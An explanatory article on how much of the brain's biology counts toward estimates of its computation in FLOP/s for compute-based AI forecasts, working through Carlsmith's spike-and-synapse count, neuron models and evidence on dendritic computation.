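# How much of the brain's biological complexity counts toward compute-based AI forecasts

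## The question and the background it needs

Some forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human abilities start by estimating how much computation the human brain does. The forecaster then works out what it would cost to train an AI system on that scale and when someone could afford it. The estimate of the brain's computation depends on which parts of its biology the forecaster counts, and neuroscientists disagree about which parts matter.

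Suppose two forecasters use the same count of brain cells, the same chip prices and the same theory of how AI systems learn. They disagree only about how much computation it takes to do the job of a single neuron, the brain's main signalling cell. One thinks it takes about 1e4 (1 followed by four zeros) arithmetic operations per second, and the other thinks it takes 1e10. A brain has roughly 1e11 neurons, so their estimates for the whole brain are 1e15 and 1e21 operations per second. These differ by a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

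Both numbers measure the compute needed to run a model of a neuron. Carlsmith (2020) worked them out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The low number is for a model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, a pair of equations that reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons with 13 operations per millisecond. The high number is for a seven-layer artificial neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to predict the output of a very detailed simulation of one cell from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

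A gap this large appears in published forecasts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which argues that artificial general intelligence is further off than many expect, takes Carlsmith's survey to support a range from about 1e15 to 1e21. That gives the top of the range more weight than Carlsmith did. He thought 1e15 was more likely than not to be enough, and he put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 1e21.

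### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron has a cell body, a tree of branches called dendrites that receive most of its inputs, and a long fibre called the axon that carries its output away. The axon splits at its end, and each tip meets another cell, usually on a dendrite, at a junction called a synapse, where a very thin gap separates the two cells.

Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of charged particles, such as sodium and potassium ions, different inside and outside the cell. This creates a voltage across the membrane, typically around −70 millivolts at rest. Inputs push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold of about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to its tips, where it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters.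 These drift across the gap to the next neuron and bind to its receptors, which opens channels and shifts that neuron's voltage.

Some synapses affect the voltage more than others, and some lower it. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect of one spike at one synapse as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and these changes are a large part of how brains learn. The firing rate is the number of spikes a neuron produces per second. Some neurons can exceed 100, but averages are far lower. *More than MACs* (2025), which compares brains with AI chips, uses a mean of 0.7 spikes per second.

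Synaptic weights also explain why people compare brains with AI systems. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called parameters, which scale the signals between units much as a synaptic weight scales the effect of a spike. *Hostages* (2026) puts the largest current networks at 1e11 to 1e12 parameters, compared with 1e14 to 1e15 synapses in a human brain. The likeness is loose, because a parameter is one number, whereas a synapse is molecular machinery that neuroscientists still only partly understand.

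This textbook account is also incomplete. Neurons release chemicals called neuromodulators, which spread through the surrounding tissue and alter whole groups of cells. Some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours through electrical synapses. About half the cells in the brain are not neurons, and many of these are glia, which biologists long thought only supported neurons but which may also help process information.

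The usual figure for the number of neurons in the human brain is 86 billion. It comes from a 2009 study in which researchers broke down brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted samples of it. The earlier standard figure, 100 billion, had no clear study behind it, as the mathematician Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. Goriely also shows that the newer figure is based on only four brains, all from men. Given the small sample and the variation within it, standard statistics place the average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with the true average likely between about 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the difference. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, the neuroscientist Lent (2025), whose group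 produced the data on the women, answered criticisms of sample size and method and defended the familiar figure, but advised caution in using such estimates.

The dispute over the number of neurons hardly matters for a compute estimate, because the extremes, 61 and 99 billion, differ only by a factor of 1.6. The synapse count is less certain. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, and the total could be from 1e14 to 1e15. Synapses are hard to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay shortly after death. But even a tenfold uncertainty is small next to the two forecasters' millionfold disagreement, almost all of which is about what happens inside and between cells rather than how many cells there are.

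### FLOP/s, running and training

A FLOP, short for floating point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The V100, a chip widely used for AI when Carlsmith wrote, performs about 1e14 FLOP/s and then cost about $10,000. Counting only raw arithmetic, matching the brain would take ten V100s, costing $100,000, by the first forecaster's estimate and ten million, costing $100 billion, by the second's.

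The brain compute figure is the number of FLOP/s that someone judges enough to do the tasks a brain does, given the right software. Brains do not perform FLOPs, but the estimate requires only that a computer performing enough of them could do the same tasks. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough. Real machines often run short of memory or bandwidth first, so a computer that reaches the brain compute figure on paper may still be unable to do those tasks.

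The figure is the compute needed to run a system, which is much less than the compute needed to train it. To train a neural network, engineers start with random parameters, give the network a very large number of examples or attempts, and adjust the parameters a little each time so that its answers improve. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, played nearly five million games against itself in training. ResNet-152, an image classifier that Carlsmith mentions, needs about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Since training consists largely of running the system over and over, a bigger system takes more compute to train as well as to run, so disagreements about neurons affect forecasts about AI.

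A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to estimate the compute needed to train human-level or transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The best-known forecast of this type is by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky describes it in plain language as an estimate of what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try.

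### Simulating, sufficing and the minimum

Someone who asks how much computation a brain does might want any of three numbers, and answering with the wrong one causes a lot of confusion.

They might want the cost of simulating the brain's physics, with a program that tracks voltages, ions or even molecules. This cost depends on how much detail the simulation includes, and there is no natural point at which to stop adding detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the hardware requirements as "radically uncertain" for this reason, and cites a span of 1e15 to 1e30 FLOP/s from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The roadmap itself goes up to 1e43 FLOP/s, for simulating the random behaviour of single molecules.

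Or they might want to know how much compute is enough to do the brain's tasks. The brain's physics then matters only where it affects the output. Carlsmith's examples of such tasks include writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. If a system running on some number of FLOP/s can do every task of this kind that a human brain can, that number is enough, even if the system's internal workings are unlike the brain's.

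Simulating a system can take far more computation than performing the same function. A V100 GPU has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2e19 FLOP/s. It actually performs 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high, purely because it counts at the wrong level. Estimates of the brain's compute based on counts of synapses or ion channels could be too high for the same reason. They could also be too low, because a model that omits something the brain relies on may need little compute but fail at the task.

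The third number is the minimum FLOP/s with which any method could do the brain's tasks, including methods that neither evolution nor engineers have found. Carlsmith distinguishes this minimum from a sufficient amount with the example of a builder who wants to know whether there are enough bricks to build a bridge across a river. The builder can count the bricks in the only existing bridge in the area or, if that bridge is steel, try to estimate how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, the builder may become confident that, say, 100,000 bricks is enough, but won't have learned how many bricks a cleverer design would save.

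Evidence from the brain therefore puts an upper limit on the minimum but gives little indication of how far below that limit the minimum lies. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, expected the minimum to be close to the limit for at least some tasks, those where the brain's methods are nearly as efficient as possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this. If Christiano is right, forecasters could learn much more about the minimum from brain data than the bridge example suggests.

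We can't say how much computing power is "equivalent" to a brain without specifying what the computer is supposed to do. In the same analogy, the number of bricks equivalent to a steel bridge depends on what the bricks are for.

Given these distinctions, the two forecasters seem to be relying on estimates of different things. Beniaguev and colleagues built their network to match a simulated cell's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. Their figure of 1e10 FLOP/s is the compute needed for that close imitation. It could be accurate for that purpose and still greatly overestimate what a neuron's contribution to thinking requires. The 1e4 FLOP/s figure may instead be too low. Izhikevich's equations reproduce the ways neurons fire with that little compute, but this does not show that 86 billion copies of them, wired together, could do what a brain does.

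### Four views of what to count

Experiments cannot yet decide between such numbers. Nobody can record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once, so nobody knows the full pattern of input a neuron receives in a living brain or how it would respond to every pattern it might receive. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found that many of them relied on a default instead. Some started with simple models that had worked in some setting and wanted a strong reason to add anything, while others started with the cell's full complexity and wanted a strong reason to leave anything out. Evidence this thin usually can't provide a strong enough reason in either case, so the conclusion depends heavily on the default. Neuroscientists can reasonably wait for better data, but forecasters have to estimate now where the science will end up.

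Many writers simply borrow a figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that a neuron's behaviour can depend on the exact timing of signals, its chemical surroundings and chance, then adopts Carlsmith's 1e15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on how much computation a civilisation could perform, uses 1e16 and acknowledges that the question has "no canonical answer", since the estimate rises by orders of magnitude as one adds dendrites, then neuromodulators and glia.

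That climb roughly separates the main views. On the simplest view, it is enough to count spikes as they arrive at synapses and allow a modest number of FLOPs for each. This approach underlies much of Carlsmith's favoured range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. A second group thinks dendrites do substantial processing of their own before a neuron fires, which multiplies the simple count. Others would multiply it further to cover the molecular machinery inside cells, the glia and the processes by which a brain learns. And some think the figure is a poor guide to dates whatever its value, because we could know that a computer can in principle do a brain's work and still have very little idea when anyone will find the software.

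## The case for a simple count of spikes and synapses

A neuron can affect what a person says or does only through the signals it sends to other cells. Of the thousands of chemical reactions inside it, those that never change these signals make no difference to how well the brain performs a task. So a model that responds to incoming signals with the same output as the neuron can do the neuron's work without most of its chemistry. Carlsmith bases his main estimate on this idea, which he first heard from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy.

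Most of the signals are spikes, and most of their effects occur at synapses. The simplest estimate therefore multiplies three numbers: how many synapses there are, how many spikes arrive at each one per second, and how many FLOPs it takes to work out what an arriving spike does. With Carlsmith's values, the two ends of the range are:

- Low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
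- High: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

The synapse count accounts for one of the four orders of magnitude between the estimates, the firing rate for another, and the compute per spike for the remaining two.

### How often spikes arrive

The best synapse count is for the neocortex, which makes up most of the brain's folded outer layer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that it has 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%, so the whole brain must have somewhat more than 1e14.

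Firing rates are harder to estimate. Recordings from living animals mostly fall between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to assume 1 to 10. He chose 0.1 to 1, largely because the brain's energy supply could not support much more. He also had reason to think recordings overstate typical rates, since electrodes tend to pick up active neurons and miss quiet ones. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that recordings miss them.

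Human recordings suggest slightly higher firing rates. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives typical baseline averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second in the cortex and hippocampus, and 10 to 20 or more for some cortical neurons during tasks. Many of these recordings come from clinical patients, and the bias towards busy cells may affect them too. Even at face value, the baseline averages fit Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second, since multiplying them by 164 trillion synapses gives about 8e13 to 7e14. But an average of 10 spikes per second across the whole brain would raise his upper figure to 1e18 FLOP/s.

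### What one spike costs

A program can imitate a spike's effect on the receiving neuron's voltage by adding the synaptic weight to a running total, which takes one FLOP.

A spike requires only an addition at each synapse, because it either arrives or doesn't, and there is no need to multiply a weight by one. Artificial neural networks multiply each unit's output by a weight before adding it, but that output is usually compared to a firing rate, which can take many values. If anything, the comparison suggests a lower FLOP count for the brain, since artificial networks use two FLOPs to process a rate that a real neuron needs several spikes to express.

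The addition doesn't have to be very precise either. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives this as 4.7 states rather than bits, which would make synapses much coarser.) Other estimates are lower, and some theorists think a synapse may have as few as two distinguishable strengths. The neuron's voltage may carry 6 or 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough, compared with 32 in standard computer arithmetic and 16 in half precision.

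Counting each spike at a synapse as one addition leaves out some biology, including the unreliability of synapses. The chance that a spike releases a given packet of neurotransmitter ranges from under 10% to over 90%. Paul Christiano thought a program could imitate this with little compute by making a random draw. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in some more complicated way.

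Timing is a more serious omission. The channels that neurotransmitter opens take time to close, so the synapse's conductance (how easily ions flow through it) rises and then fades over some milliseconds. If two spikes arrive close together, their effects overlap, and the total depends on the gap between them. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar counted 40 FLOPs per spike for a filter that reproduces this response over 20 milliseconds. He added one FLOP for a multiplication and at least ten for learning, though how much compute learning needs is a separate dispute. At roughly 50 FLOPs per spike, 2.4e14 synapses each receiving 5 spikes per second would need 6e16 FLOP/s, which he regarded as a lower bound.

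Carlsmith found it plausible that this timing affects what the brain can do, though two of his experts thought a model could summarise it easily or ignore it. Nobody has measured the right number of FLOPs per spike. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and includes a safety margin for anything else he might have missed.

### Counting events or counting milliseconds

The estimates above count computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at each time step, often once a millisecond. For 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, a thousand updates a second requires 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. The low end of that range equals the high end of the spike-based estimate.

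Almost all the extra work of updating every synapse each millisecond is spent on synapses that aren't receiving a spike. At one spike per second, 999 of every 1,000 updates occur without a spike, and at 0.1 per second, 9,999 of every 10,000 do. If the weight isn't changing, each of these updates adds zero. A program can skip them, as does a cortical simulator that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009, which updates its neurons at every time step but its synapses only when a spike arrives. Much AI hardware does waste effort multiplying by zero, but that isn't evidence about brains.

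Counting spikes arriving at synapses seems right for the immediate effect of a spike. Even a conductance that fades between spikes need not require much computation, since a program can calculate how far it has faded when the next spike arrives. The case for counting time steps instead is stronger if several quantities at a synapse keep affecting one another between spikes, as they might during learning.

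Some of the higher published figures come from this choice. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which counts time steps. (The roadmap's own inputs of 1e15 components, 10 FLOPs each and 1,000 steps a second seem to give 1e19, an inconsistency that Carlsmith noticed.)

A more recent example is *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which estimates 8.6e16 to 1.7e18 FLOP/s. It assumes that each of 86 billion neurons uses 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, which is the fastest a neuron could fire given the brief pause it needs after each spike. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same multiplication gives about 9e12 to 9e14 FLOP/s. The paper's figure is high because of the firing rate it assumes, so it isn't evidence that a neuron does more than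 the simple count allows.

### Deciding whether to fire

A neuron also has to turn its inputs into spikes of its own. If a program must check every neuron each millisecond, it does so 1,000 to 10,000 times as often as a spike arrives at a typical synapse. But there are also 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, so the two factors roughly cancel, and computing when neurons fire takes an amount of compute in the same range as simulating the synapses.

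The compute needed for each check depends on the neuron model. The threshold unit common in AI systems takes the least. It adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Izhikevich's two equations take more, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes the most because it uses several equations to track the currents that different ions carry through the membrane. The model's single-compartment form treats the whole cell as having one voltage. Carlsmith takes the compute figures for the last two models from Izhikevich's own comparison, without verifying them.

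| Neuron model | Cost of one step | Length of step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 FLOP | 10 ms | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 FLOP | 1 ms | about 1e4 | about 1e15 |
| Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 FLOP | 0.1 ms | about 1e6 | about 1e17 |

These compute estimates could be lower if a program doesn't have to check so often whether a neuron fires. Christiano suggested that it could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then work out all the spikes at once. Sarpeshkar counted a firing decision only when the neuron fired, at 1,200 FLOPs each. With Carlsmith's firing rates, that gives only about 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, even though 1,200 FLOPs is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for a full millisecond.

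Izhikevich ruled out the simplest spiking models, known as integrate-and-fire, which add up input until it crosses a threshold. They take 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond, but the basic version can't reproduce some common behaviour, such as the way many cortical cells fire quickly at first and then slow down. His own model can, with about the same amount of compute. He also argued that it differs from a class of detailed Hodgkin-Huxley-type models only by a change of coordinates. If he is right, the hundredfold extra compute those models need adds nothing that matters here.

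Simple models also predict real spikes fairly well. In a review of experiments on cells in a dish, Naud and Gerstner (2012) reported that improved versions of integrate-and-fire and similar models captured 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and 60% to 100% of those in one type of inhibitory cell. In rats doing a memory task, a model by Song and colleagues (2007) used the spikes entering a region of the hippocampus to predict that region's own spikes, millisecond by millisecond, with about 95% accuracy.

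The dish experiments have a serious gap, however. The researchers injected current directly into the cell body, so the results don't show whether the models capture what dendrites do with thousands of separate inputs. Nobody knows what most neurons contribute to a task, so it's also unclear whether predicting 80% of the spikes is enough. Carlsmith compares this to predicting the volume, rhythm and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

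Some evidence suggests that the brain doesn't need every spike to be exact. When Izhikevich and Edelman (2007) changed one spike out of millions in a large simulation, the network's entire firing pattern was different within half a second. Noise in real brains constantly shifts spikes, yet people still think normally. Whatever the brain relies on must withstand such changes, and average firing rates would do so better than exact spike times. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many places but not everywhere. Owls, for instance, locate sounds with neurons that respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. If the whole brain needed such precision, a simulation with one-millisecond steps would be at least a hundred times too coarse.

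Artificial networks also support a simple count. Their units are about as simple as possible, and engineers can often replace one threshold function with another without much harm. This suggests that what matters may be some nonlinear response to the summed input, and much less how a cell produces it. Real neurons could still work quite differently, but no detailed biological model has a comparable record of performing useful tasks, and artificial networks have become far more capable since Carlsmith made this point in 2020.

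Limits on how much information a neuron receives and sends don't show by themselves that its computation is simple. By a rough estimate, a neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends out about 10, and several experts took this as a sign that it can't be doing anything very complicated. But a problem with a small input and output can still require a huge computation. Factoring RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took some 900 years of processor time. Neurons surely don't factor large numbers, but we would need some further reason to think that what they do is easier.

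Carlsmith uses the Hodgkin-Huxley figure of 1e17 FLOP/s as his upper estimate for firing decisions and thinks it is probably more than necessary. He expects many computational neuroscientists would agree.

### Older and newer counts

People were making this calculation long before Carlsmith, who quotes versions by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the chip designer Carver Mead (1990), Nick Bostrom (1998), the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). The last column of the table shows each estimate recalculated assuming one event per synapse per second.

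| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Published total per second | Events per second at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 1e15 | 10 | 1e16 | 1e15 |
| Mead | 1e16 | 10 | 1e16 | 1e16 |
| Bostrom | 5e14 | 100 | 1e17 | 5e14 |
| Kurzweil | 1e14 | 200 | 2e16 | 1e14 |
| Tegmark | 1e15 | 1 | 1e15 | 1e15 |

The totals aren't in quite the same units. Bostrom, for example, counted five bits per signal. Mead's total also seems to contain an error, since his inputs multiply to 1e17. Still, it's fairly clear from the table that the four older totals are above Carlsmith's starting range of 1e13 to 1e15 events per second because they are based on synapses being active 10 to 200 times a second, while he thinks the true rate is at most about one. Most of the spread that remains in the last column comes from the synapse counts, and Mead's count is ten times the top of the range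 used now.

None of these differences is about how the brain computes. All five authors assumed that one event at one synapse is the right unit to count, so their rough agreement is no evidence for that assumption.

The latest estimates mostly repeat the count with new inputs. The mean firing rate in *More than MACs* implies 7e13 to 7e14 synaptic operations per second. For a brain running on 20 watts, that is 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt, and most of the 170 AI chips in the paper's survey fall below the lower number. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites estimates in the literature from 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s and places those that count only spikes at synapses at the low end. With Carlsmith's inputs and one FLOP per spike, such a count gives at most 1e15 FLOP/s.

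### Why the count may be too high

The simple count treats every neuron and synapse as contributing separately to the computation, but the brain may not use them that way. Single neurons are noisy, so the brain often seems to represent one quantity through the combined activity of a large group of them, which is known as population coding. A computer doesn't have this noise, so it could store the quantity once.

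Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) describe evidence from recordings that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, so about ten numbers can describe its state at any moment. If a program could track those numbers instead of every neuron, it might need far less than 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith found this plausible and, with more time, would have investigated it first.

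But the evidence doesn't yet justify dividing the estimate by a hundred or more. The animals in such experiments usually do very simple tasks, which may be why their brain activity looks simple. Even if ten numbers can describe a network's state, working out what those numbers will be a moment later could still require much of the computation that the thousands of neurons do.

The V100 example, where counting transistors gave a figure 200,000 times too high, is a different reason to expect an overestimate. Actual simulations of chips can be just as wasteful. When programmers simulated the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, transistor by transistor, a computer running at about 1 GHz ran the simulated chip at only about 1 kHz, using around a million of its own cycles for each simulated cycle.

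We can correct the V100 figure because we know how the chip works, but we don't know whether a synapse is more like a transistor, which does a tiny part of one operation, or a complete arithmetic unit. Better data might not settle this. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything, and still could not meaningfully explain how it processes information. The chip comparison is a good reason to take lower figures seriously, but we can't use it to determine how much lower they should be.

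The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers don't face. It has to fit in a skull and grow from a genome too small to specify every connection, and evolution could only modify earlier brains. Some of the brain's activity may exist only to cope with these limits.

Leaving out parts of the brain would lower the compute estimate only modestly. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one are reportedly only mildly impaired. But others are severely affected, and some tasks, perhaps surgery or calligraphy, probably depend on it. Even removing 80% of the compute would lower the estimate by less than one order of magnitude.

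### How much confidence the range deserves

Carlsmith has a background in philosophy, and most of the experts he consulted were neuroscientists. He tried several methods and gave the most weight to the one described here. His median is around 1e15 FLOP/s, but it applies to one fairly brain-like type of model. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter account of the same work, he says he finds the arguments for budgets below 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s more convincing than the arguments that more is necessary.

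Carlsmith's estimates for synapses and for firing decisions both come out at 1e13 to 1e17, but he explains that he did not work them out independently. He started from one FLOP per spike through a synapse and then checked what an extra factor of 10 to 100 would cover. The two ranges match partly because of this procedure, so their agreement shouldn't count as confirmation.

He also warns that his choice of experts probably favoured those who expect lower requirements, because he spoke to people who were willing to discuss the question, some of whom other interviewees had recommended. An informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation gave a very different answer, favouring a level of detail between a spiking network, at 1e18 FLOP/s, and a model of the cell's metabolism, at 1e25. The people there were thinking about copying a brain rather than matching its abilities, which explains some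 of the difference. Neuroscience has no consensus on this question, so it would be unwise to treat either group's view as one.

Carlsmith thought dendrites were the largest source of uncertainty about the compute needed for firing decisions. The simple count treats a neuron's inputs as a single sum. In a real cell, inputs arrive at different places on a branching tree of dendrites, and the branches can respond to particular combinations of inputs before any signal reaches the cell body.

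## The case that dendrites make each neuron a network

The simple count uses neuron models without dendrites, which neuroscientists call point neurons. In Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*, the computational neuroscientist Bartlett Mel describes a point neuron as "collapsed into a point in space".

Mel and many others who study dendrites think this leaves out much of what a neuron does. In their view, a single branch can act like a unit in an artificial neural network, combining its own inputs and passing on a transformed result. A neuron with many branches would then be a small network. Compute estimates depend heavily on the number of units in that network, and published figures range from a few dozen to about a thousand.

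### Why a branch does more than add

A dendrite with no special channels behaves like a leaky electrical cable. Current that enters at a synapse spreads towards the cell body, and some of it escapes through the membrane on the way, so a distant input arrives weaker and more spread out in time. Wilfrid Rall worked out the mathematics in the 1950s and 1960s. In Rall's solution, which Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, summarise, the voltage after a brief input is a sum of infinitely many exponential decays:

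V(t) = c₀e^(−t/τ₀) + c₁e^(−t/τ₁) + c₂e^(−t/τ₂) + …

The time constants τ are the same throughout the tree, but the coefficients c depend on the location. The first and slowest term, which is the only one a point neuron has, describes the whole cell losing its charge. The faster terms describe voltage evening out between parts of the tree.

Cable effects alone don't let a branch compute much. A program could imitate much of what they do by giving distant synapses smaller weights and slower responses. Two neighbouring synapses on a branch with only cable effects also produce slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, because each brings the local voltage closer to the level at which current stops flowing through the other.

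NMDA receptors can reverse this. These receptors respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, but at rest a magnesium ion blocks most of their channels, and only a rise in the local voltage drives it out. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a standard formula for the share of the full conductance available at a voltage of V millivolts, with magnesium at its usual concentration:

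share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.077V) / 3.57)

This gives about 2% at −70 millivolts, close to a neuron's resting voltage, 14% at −40 and 43% at −20. The current through one synapse therefore depends on how active neighbouring synapses are. A few active synapses have little effect, but enough of them raise the local voltage, which unblocks more channels and raises the voltage further. The result is an NMDA spike, a voltage surge in one stretch of dendrite that can last for tens of milliseconds.

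This lets clustered inputs produce more than their sum. In slices of rat cortex, nearby inputs on one thin branch combine along an S-shaped curve, where the response is weak at first, then rises steeply and levels off, while inputs on different branches simply add. The effect also depends on timing. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the response of synapses with both NMDA receptors and the faster AMPA type was clearly larger than the sum of their inputs when those inputs were spread over time, but mostly smaller when they all arrived at the same instant.

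Dendrites also have sodium and calcium channels that can produce local spikes. Sodium spikes are fast and need inputs to arrive within a few milliseconds of one another on a short stretch of branch. They often fade before they reach the cell body. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, simulated a cell from the hippocampus and found that these spikes changed the cell body's voltage only slightly, yet had a disproportionate effect on when the cell fired. Calcium spikes are larger and last longer. In the large pyramidal neurons of the cortex's fifth layer, they start near the top of the apical dendrite, the main trunk that rises from the cell body towards the brain's surface.

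### A neuron as two layers

If branches respond separately and the cell body adds up their responses, the neuron should behave like an artificial network with two layers. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) tested this in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, using a compartmental model of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus. A compartmental model simulates a cell as many pieces, each with its own voltage. They activated dozens of synapses at high frequency in different arrangements across the cell's apical dendrites and recorded how fast it fired.

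They then tried to predict the firing rate with a much simpler formula. In the first layer, each of the cell's several dozen thin end branches summed its own inputs and passed the total through an S-shaped curve. In the second layer, the cell added the results and applied a threshold. This two-layer formula explained 94% of the variance in the firing rate, compared with 82% for a one-layer formula.

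The unexplained variance fell from 18% to 6%, a substantial improvement. But a point neuron already captured most of the behaviour, and the test covered only average firing rates, so it provides little evidence about the timing of individual spikes.

A network this small also takes little compute. If a neuron has 50 branches and a program uses 10 FLOPs every millisecond to compute each branch's curve, that adds 5e5 FLOP/s per neuron. For 1e11 neurons, the total is 5e16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17. Someone can therefore accept that a neuron is a two-layer network and keep roughly the same estimate of the brain's compute.

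### Dendrites in moving rats and human tissue

Moore and colleagues (2017) looked for dendritic spikes in freely moving rats. They implanted fine electrodes in the cortex and recorded voltages that appeared to come from the far ends of dendrites. These dendrites produced spikes 5 to 10 times as often as cell bodies did. Some of these spikes may have started at the cell body and travelled back into the dendrites. But if the cell bodies of those neurons fired at typical rates, they fired too rarely to account for most of the dendritic spikes, which must have started locally.

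This is good evidence that local spikes are a normal part of brain activity and don't only happen in a dish. It doesn't by itself show that modeling a neuron takes a lot of compute. At the top of Carlsmith's range, a cell body fires once a second, so each branch might spike 10 times a second. Fifty branches would produce 500 local spikes a second, far fewer than the 10,000 spikes that could arrive at the cell's synapses each second.

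For *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from neurons in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They attached one electrode to a neuron's cell body and another to its dendrite. They chose layers 2 and 3, which are especially thick in humans and contain neurons with large dendritic trees.

The dendrites produced calcium spikes that nobody had described before. An ordinary spike is all or nothing, so a stronger input may produce more spikes but not larger ones. These calcium spikes were largest when the input just reached the threshold, and they shrank as the input grew stronger. A dendrite of this type can therefore respond to a moderate input but barely respond to a strong one.

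That property allows a cell to compute "exclusive or", or XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A point neuron can't compute it. Let the two inputs contribute a and b to the sum, and let the threshold be T. The cell must stay silent when both inputs are off, so T must be above zero. It must fire for either input alone, so a and b must each be at least T. But then a + b is at least 2T, so the cell also fires when both inputs are on, when it should be silent. The usual solution in artificial networks is to add a second layer.

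When Gidon and colleagues added the new spikes to a compartmental model, either of two groups of synapses on the apical dendrite could trigger a dendritic spike alone, but activating both together suppressed it. Shapira and colleagues describe the simulated cell as computing several logical functions at once: the apical dendrite computes XOR, other branches use NMDA spikes to respond only when inputs coincide, and the cell body fires if any of these signals is strong enough.

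The recordings established that the unusual spikes exist, but the XOR result comes from a simulation based on them. Li and colleagues tested the result under more realistic, irregular input, using models of three human neurons. Each modelled cell fired when only one of two groups of synapses was active and fell silent when both were, whether the synapses were clustered or scattered. The effect disappeared when all the synapses in a group fired at once. Nobody yet knows how often the brain's own activity meets the conditions for the effect. Matthew Larkum, who led the recordings, said in remarks republished by ECN, a Berlin neuroscience centre, that researchers lack information on how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active, and know almost nothing about them in species other than humans and rodents.

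A single neuron's ability to compute XOR is strong evidence that the point neuron is not an exact description. It is weak evidence for a large compute figure, because three threshold units can compute XOR: one detects either input, one detects both, and one subtracts the second unit's output from the first's.

### Training a network to imitate one neuron

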